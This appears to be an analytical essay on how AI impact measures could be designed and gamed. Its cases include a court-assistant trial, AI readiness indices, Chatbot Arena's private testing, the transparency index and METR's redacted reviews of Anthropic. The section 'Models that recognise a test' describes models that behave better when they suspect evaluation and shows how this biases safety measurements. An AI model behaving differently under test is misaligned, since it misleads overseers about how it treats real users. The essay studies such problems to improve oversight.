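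The ministry would want to know whether cases move faster, so the first outcome is time to decision. It is safer to measure this by the share of cases filed in the first half of 2028 that were decided within 180 days than by the average length of the cases that finished that year. The average is misleading because it leaves out cases that are still open. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, the same durations Shah and Levy use to illustrate this problem. Among cases filed in early 2028, only the six-month ones will have finished by December, so the courts would appear to have become twice as fast.

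Faster decisions are worth little if they are worse, so the second outcome is reversal on appeal. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 5 to 6 per cent of decisions, the ministry would need about 8,100 decisions in each group if decisions were independent. It needs more because decisions from the same court tend to resemble each other. Appeals also take time, so the ministry should follow the 2028 decisions for several years. It should count reversals as a share of all decisions, not of appeals. If well-written judgments discouraged weak appeals, the share of appeals ending in reversal would rise and the assistant would look harmful.

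The third outcome is unequal treatment. The researchers could give judges in both groups invented case files that differ only in the names, and see whether the gap in rulings between, for instance, majority and minority names is wider in the courts with the assistant. Comparing how often men and women win real cases is not enough, because they may bring different cases. Judges may be more careful with a file they suspect is a test, but that should affect judges in both groups.

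The last outcome is litigants' trust, measured by asking them after the hearing whether it was fair and whether the judge understood their side. Losers are usually less satisfied than winners, so the survey has to reach both and record who won. Half of the interviews could take place before the litigants learn the result.

Forty courts is a small sample. If the average duration in a typical court drifts by 15 days a year for reasons unrelated to AI, the trial can reliably detect only an effect of about 13 days or more. It could easily miss a useful saving of a week, so the ministry should publish the range of effects consistent with the data.

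The ministry also needs to decide in advance when to stop the trial. If officials check the results every quarter and end the trial as soon as a benefit is significant at the 5 per cent level, four checks raise the chance of finding a benefit where none exists to about 13 per cent. So the trial should run for its full year however good the early figures are. The rule for harm should be different. An independent panel could check the data every month and suspend the assistant in all courts if, say, two people lost their liberty because of a judgment that relied on an invented precedent. The ministry should write down that number before the trial begins, since it will be tempted to find excuses afterwards.

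### What a comparison group cannot reveal

Even a perfect version of this trial would measure only the effect of the judges' assistant. Lawyers and litigants in all 40 courts would have chatbots throughout. If the chatbots doubled the number of lawsuits, the queue would lengthen in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the added delay. The ministry could truthfully report that AI had saved 20 days per case even though waiting times had reached a record high that year.

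The same problem arises wherever AI reaches everybody at once or one person's use affects another. A tenant with a chatbot may do better against a landlord without one, and an experiment could measure that gain. Once landlords have chatbots too, the gain may disappear, and both sides may be filing longer documents. Researchers can't measure the overall effect directly, because they have no identical country without AI for comparison. They can compare a country with its own past or with slower adopters abroad, but they then have to argue about how much of the difference is due to debt, budgets and politics, as they do over self-represented lawsuits.

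A one-year trial also misses slow changes. Young judges who have never drafted a judgment themselves may be worse at spotting a bad one in 2040, but by then the trial will be long over and the comparison courts will have had the assistant since 2029. Keeping a few courts without it for a decade would help, though a ministry would struggle to explain to people in those towns why they had to wait longer. An easier substitute is to have a random sample of judges in every court decide a few cases a year without the assistant, and to track how well they do.

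Rare disasters are the hardest to catch in a trial. Suppose the assistant has a 1 in 200 chance each year, in any one court, of causing a grave failure such as leaking the names of protected witnesses. A trial in 20 courts would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure in a year, but a country that installed the assistant in 2,000 courts could expect ten a year. The odds are harder to estimate when all courts run the same model, because a single bad update could affect every court on the same day, and a hundred combined years of use in separate courts without a failure would not reveal that risk. Before adoption, the ministry would have to pay people to try to make the assistant fail, and make sure that the courts could work without it at a day's notice.

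## How AI impact measures could be gamed

Both the ministry that bought the courts' AI assistant and the company that sold it would want the trial to succeed. A minister may have promised voters shorter queues, and a developer with good scores can win contracts and argue for lighter regulation. A rival company or a campaign group would gain from bad scores, and could send an incident database several reports of the same failure. Most measures of AI's effects on society are too new to have a record of manipulation, but governments and developers have already responded to related scores.

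### Governments and AI readiness

AI readiness indices rate how well prepared countries are to adopt AI or to cope with its effects. *Are we ready for AI* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) argues that governments "invest for the index", spending on what raises their score instead of what their citizens need. Saudi Arabia's 2024 AI strategy, for example, aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI. The United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI ministries and recruited talent from abroad, partly, in Levy Yeyati's view, to climb innovation rankings. Several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to attract index makers' attention, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out.

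This evidence is thin. Setting a target rank shows that a government cares about a ranking, but does not prove that it has wasted money. Engineers who move to Abu Dhabi do work there. Levy Yeyati calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal, and also reports that Brazil and Chile invested in ethics frameworks that earned them little credit in the rankings. Governments therefore do not always choose what would most improve their scores.

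Governments' opportunity to game an index is easier to show. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. According to Puerta Pereira, the 2024 edition uses equal weights at every level. It has three pillars, the government pillar has four dimensions, and one of those dimensions has a single indicator, the national AI strategy. The strategy therefore makes up a twelfth of the total (1/3 × 1/4), or 8.3 points out of 100, while a country's spending on software makes up only 2.2 points. In the 2023 edition, about nine points separated India in 45th place from China in 23rd, so a government without a strategy could climb a long way, though only once, by publishing one that earned full marks.

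The indices also differ on which countries are ahead. Here are some of the ranks that Levy Yeyati collected, with the number of countries in each index.

| Index | Countries | Estonia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness | 191 | 5th | 29th | 65th |
| Oxford Government AI Readiness | 183 | 21st | 23rd | 45th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 138 | 6th | 32nd | 25th |
| Tortoise Global AI Index | 83 | 32nd | 2nd | 10th |
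| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy | 36 | 32nd | 2nd | 4th |

India's gap is smaller than it looks, because 4th out of 36 countries and 65th out of 191 are both in the upper part of the table. Estonia's gap is larger than it looks, because 32nd out of 36 is close to the bottom. The Stanford index counts totals such as published papers and private investment, which puts Estonia, with 1.4 million people, at a disadvantage. Across five leading indices, the average correlation between scores was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two newer indices.

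A government can exploit disagreement between indices without changing anything, by quoting whichever index ranks it highest. The disagreement also makes it harder to game every index at once, because a government that publishes a strategy to raise its score on one index gains little on another that counts start-ups.

Levy Yeyati proposes an Adaptive AI Readiness Index instead. It would assess every country on basics such as digital infrastructure. Each country would then choose further modules, such as innovation or social resilience, and set the weights after consulting business and civil society. The index would measure each country's progress towards its own goals without ranking countries against each other, and lenders would not tie money to it.

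This would remove the reward for beating other countries, but a government that picks its own goals can pick easy ones. It could also drop a module when the results became embarrassing, unless it had to commit to its choices for several years. Levy Yeyati concedes that country-specific measures would be hard to compare, and would therefore publish them alongside a standard composite index. But newspapers would print the composite's rankings, and governments would again have a reason to compete for a higher rank.

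### Developers and a public ranking of chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many versions of a model in private and published a score only for the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

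Choosing among scores helps a developer even if all its versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The operator, now called Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap and the difference is just noise.

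Arena is right about that. With margins of error of about 21 points either way, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer exploits this noise when it can choose which score to publish. If it tested 27 equally good versions with those margins and published the highest score, that score would be about 21 points too high on average.

The advantage fades after a model's release because users keep voting, and fresh votes gradually dilute the lucky ones. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains but report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely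 on how much variation the researchers assumed. That objection is sound, and Arena's smaller figure is more credible for identical versions.

Real versions of a model differ, however, and Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best one. That is true if the version voters like best is also the best for other purposes and is the one people can use. Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranked version may have been slightly different, "optimized for conversationality".

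Nobody disputes that private testing took place. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It also says it publishes results only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison found Arena's first response disappointing because it did not address developers' ability to hide their worse scores. Several of the critics also have a stake, since they work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking.

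The two sides also argued over who benefits from the users' questions, which developers can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that this was a fixed test of 500 questions with an AI judge, not a vote by users. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a developer could gain in the real ranking, but it shows that training on one kind of question can raise a score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

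A developer could use the same tactics on an AI impact measure. Without falsifying any figures, it could run ten surveys on whether its chatbot makes people lonelier and publish only the most favourable one.

### A transparency score that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the data they train on and how they handle misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

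Much of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. This reactivity was useful because readers learned things they could not have found out before. But some points were easy to earn. A company could get one for describing a language model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation".

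Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the later fall as a real decline, while noting that the criteria had changed. The mix of companies had also changed. The 2025 edition added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, and without them the average would have been 49. Nine companies were in both editions. Eight of them fell by about 6 points on average, calculated from figures in Wan and colleagues, and the ninth also fell slightly. So roughly two thirds of the 17-point drop came from the change in which companies were included.

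Stricter criteria probably explain part of the remaining 6 points. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were derived from old ones and 55 were new. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. Anthropic and Mistral had also submitted their own reports the year before, but in 2025 the researchers had to prepare them and could find less than a company can disclose about itself.

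New criteria can't explain the whole fall in scores, because some companies withdrew information. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped saying how much data it had trained on. Meta's score fell 29 points under the same criteria, while IBM's rose 31. Wan and colleagues do not say how much of the overall fall each cause explains. To find out, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures with the 2025 criteria, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did when it recalculated old scores for its rule-of-law dashboard.

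The new rules leave some room for gaming. A company that is contractually barred from disclosing something generally still gets the point if it explains the restriction. Companies could therefore agree to confidentiality clauses without losing credit for transparency, though there is no evidence that any has done so. A company can also refuse to take part. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers partly made up for this by scoring six others that had not submitted reports.

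### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise a test from the wording of a question and answer it differently. Most people in a country carry on as usual while it is being assessed. Officials can tidy up a courthouse before an inspection, but they cannot lower the murder rate for the week in which a pollster visits. In experiments since 2025, researchers have found that some leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to suspect a test. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, the evaluation group METR raised this concern in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's safety case for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

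Developers can game a measure without intending to. If a developer trains a model on many examples of careful answers, mostly to questions that look like test questions, the model may learn to be careful mainly with such questions.

Suppose researchers use conversations with invented users to measure how often a chatbot confirms a user's delusion. If the chatbot confirms 5 per cent of delusions in ordinary use but only 1 per cent when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the researchers will measure 1.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). Adding more invented conversations would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the figure. A later model that was better at recognising tests would also appear safer, even if it confirmed real users' delusions just as often.

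Testers can make their questions more realistic, such as by basing them on real conversations. They can also compare test results with a sample of ordinary use, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Both methods require data that the developer controls.

### Developers hold the evidence

AI developers collect most data on how people use their products, just as governments collect most crime statistics. In the 2025 transparency index, companies earned on average only a quarter of the available points for usage data, and none published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Sometimes developers don't have the data themselves. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say they lack information from the customers who build services on their models. An auditor studying how a bank's chatbot treats borrowers would therefore have to ask the bank.

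Outsiders who get access may not be able to publish what they see. In 2026 METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and an auditor of social impact would face the same obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

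Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but a company that wanted to hide bad results could give the same reason. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust the one METR chose.

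Access still revealed uncertainty that the public could not have known about. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public statement matched the private central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters when an estimate is close to a threshold.

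An auditor can also catch weak methods. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. A company that surveyed its users about social effects could make the same mistakes, deliberately or not.

These reviews depend on the company's cooperation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts and answered questions. METR staff acknowledged at the time that their practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. An AI auditor would need to draw its own sample from the original logs, as the English police inspectors did with crime reports, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out the worst conversations.

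### Remedies and their costs

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them. But when a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every question when it is asked. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who connect to Chatbot Arena this way can collect all the questions put to their models. A tester would therefore have to write new questions for each round, which is expensive. Outsiders also cannot check whether secret questions are fair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would let critics examine it, though only after the scores had come out. Secrecy also does not prevent test recognition, because a model can recognise the style of a question it has never seen.

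Changing the indicators regularly makes them harder to prepare for, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time, as the transparency index shows. A publisher can keep a fixed core of indicators to track the trend and rotate the rest. The nine unchanged indicators in the 2025 edition are too few for this, since one answer would move a company's score on them by 11 points out of 100. A core of 30 would give steadier scores, but companies would know which 30 to prepare for. The publisher could also score one year under both the old and the new criteria, but this would nearly double the scoring work.

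AI could reduce the work of collecting information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six companies alongside their own team. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to check its findings.

Before an audit starts, auditors need an agreement on what the company may withhold. Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence about its research methods is much weaker for evidence about social effects. A count of users who acted on a false belief would not help a rival build a better model, though it might embarrass the company. Privacy is a better reason for secrecy, but auditors can mostly protect it by working on the company's own systems and taking away only totals. The public still has to trust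 a small number of auditors, who need the company's goodwill to be invited back unless the law gives them a right of access.

Legal duties reduce that dependence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise future transparency scores, partly because they aligned their indicators with the official template. But the Act requires developers to publish little else, and a summary of training data doesn't show what happened to users. A law on social effects could start by requiring companies to report how many people use each large service, in which countries and for what purposes. Those numbers are needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Legal duties are rigid, however, because companies will tend to report only what the law lists, and legislators may need years to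 add a new kind of harm.

Without an overall ranking, there is no temptation to chase heavily weighted indicators. The European Commission's AI Watch index, which Puerta Pereira describes, analyses each indicator separately and has no combined score. A company or government can still advertise its best indicator and ignore the rest, and journalists may pay less attention to results they cannot sum up in a headline. Publishers could limit selective quotation by naming a few main indicators before they collect the data.

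The most direct remedy for selective publication is to publish every result. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish results for all model versions, including private ones, and set a public limit on how many versions each developer can test at once, perhaps three. Arena's preliminary plans are milder. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. For an AI impact measure, developers could register each study before it began and commit to publishing the result. They might then study fewer harms, because they could no longer keep bad results private. A reasonable compromise would let them test privately for faults but forbid them to cite any of those tests in advertising or to a regulator unless they published all of them.
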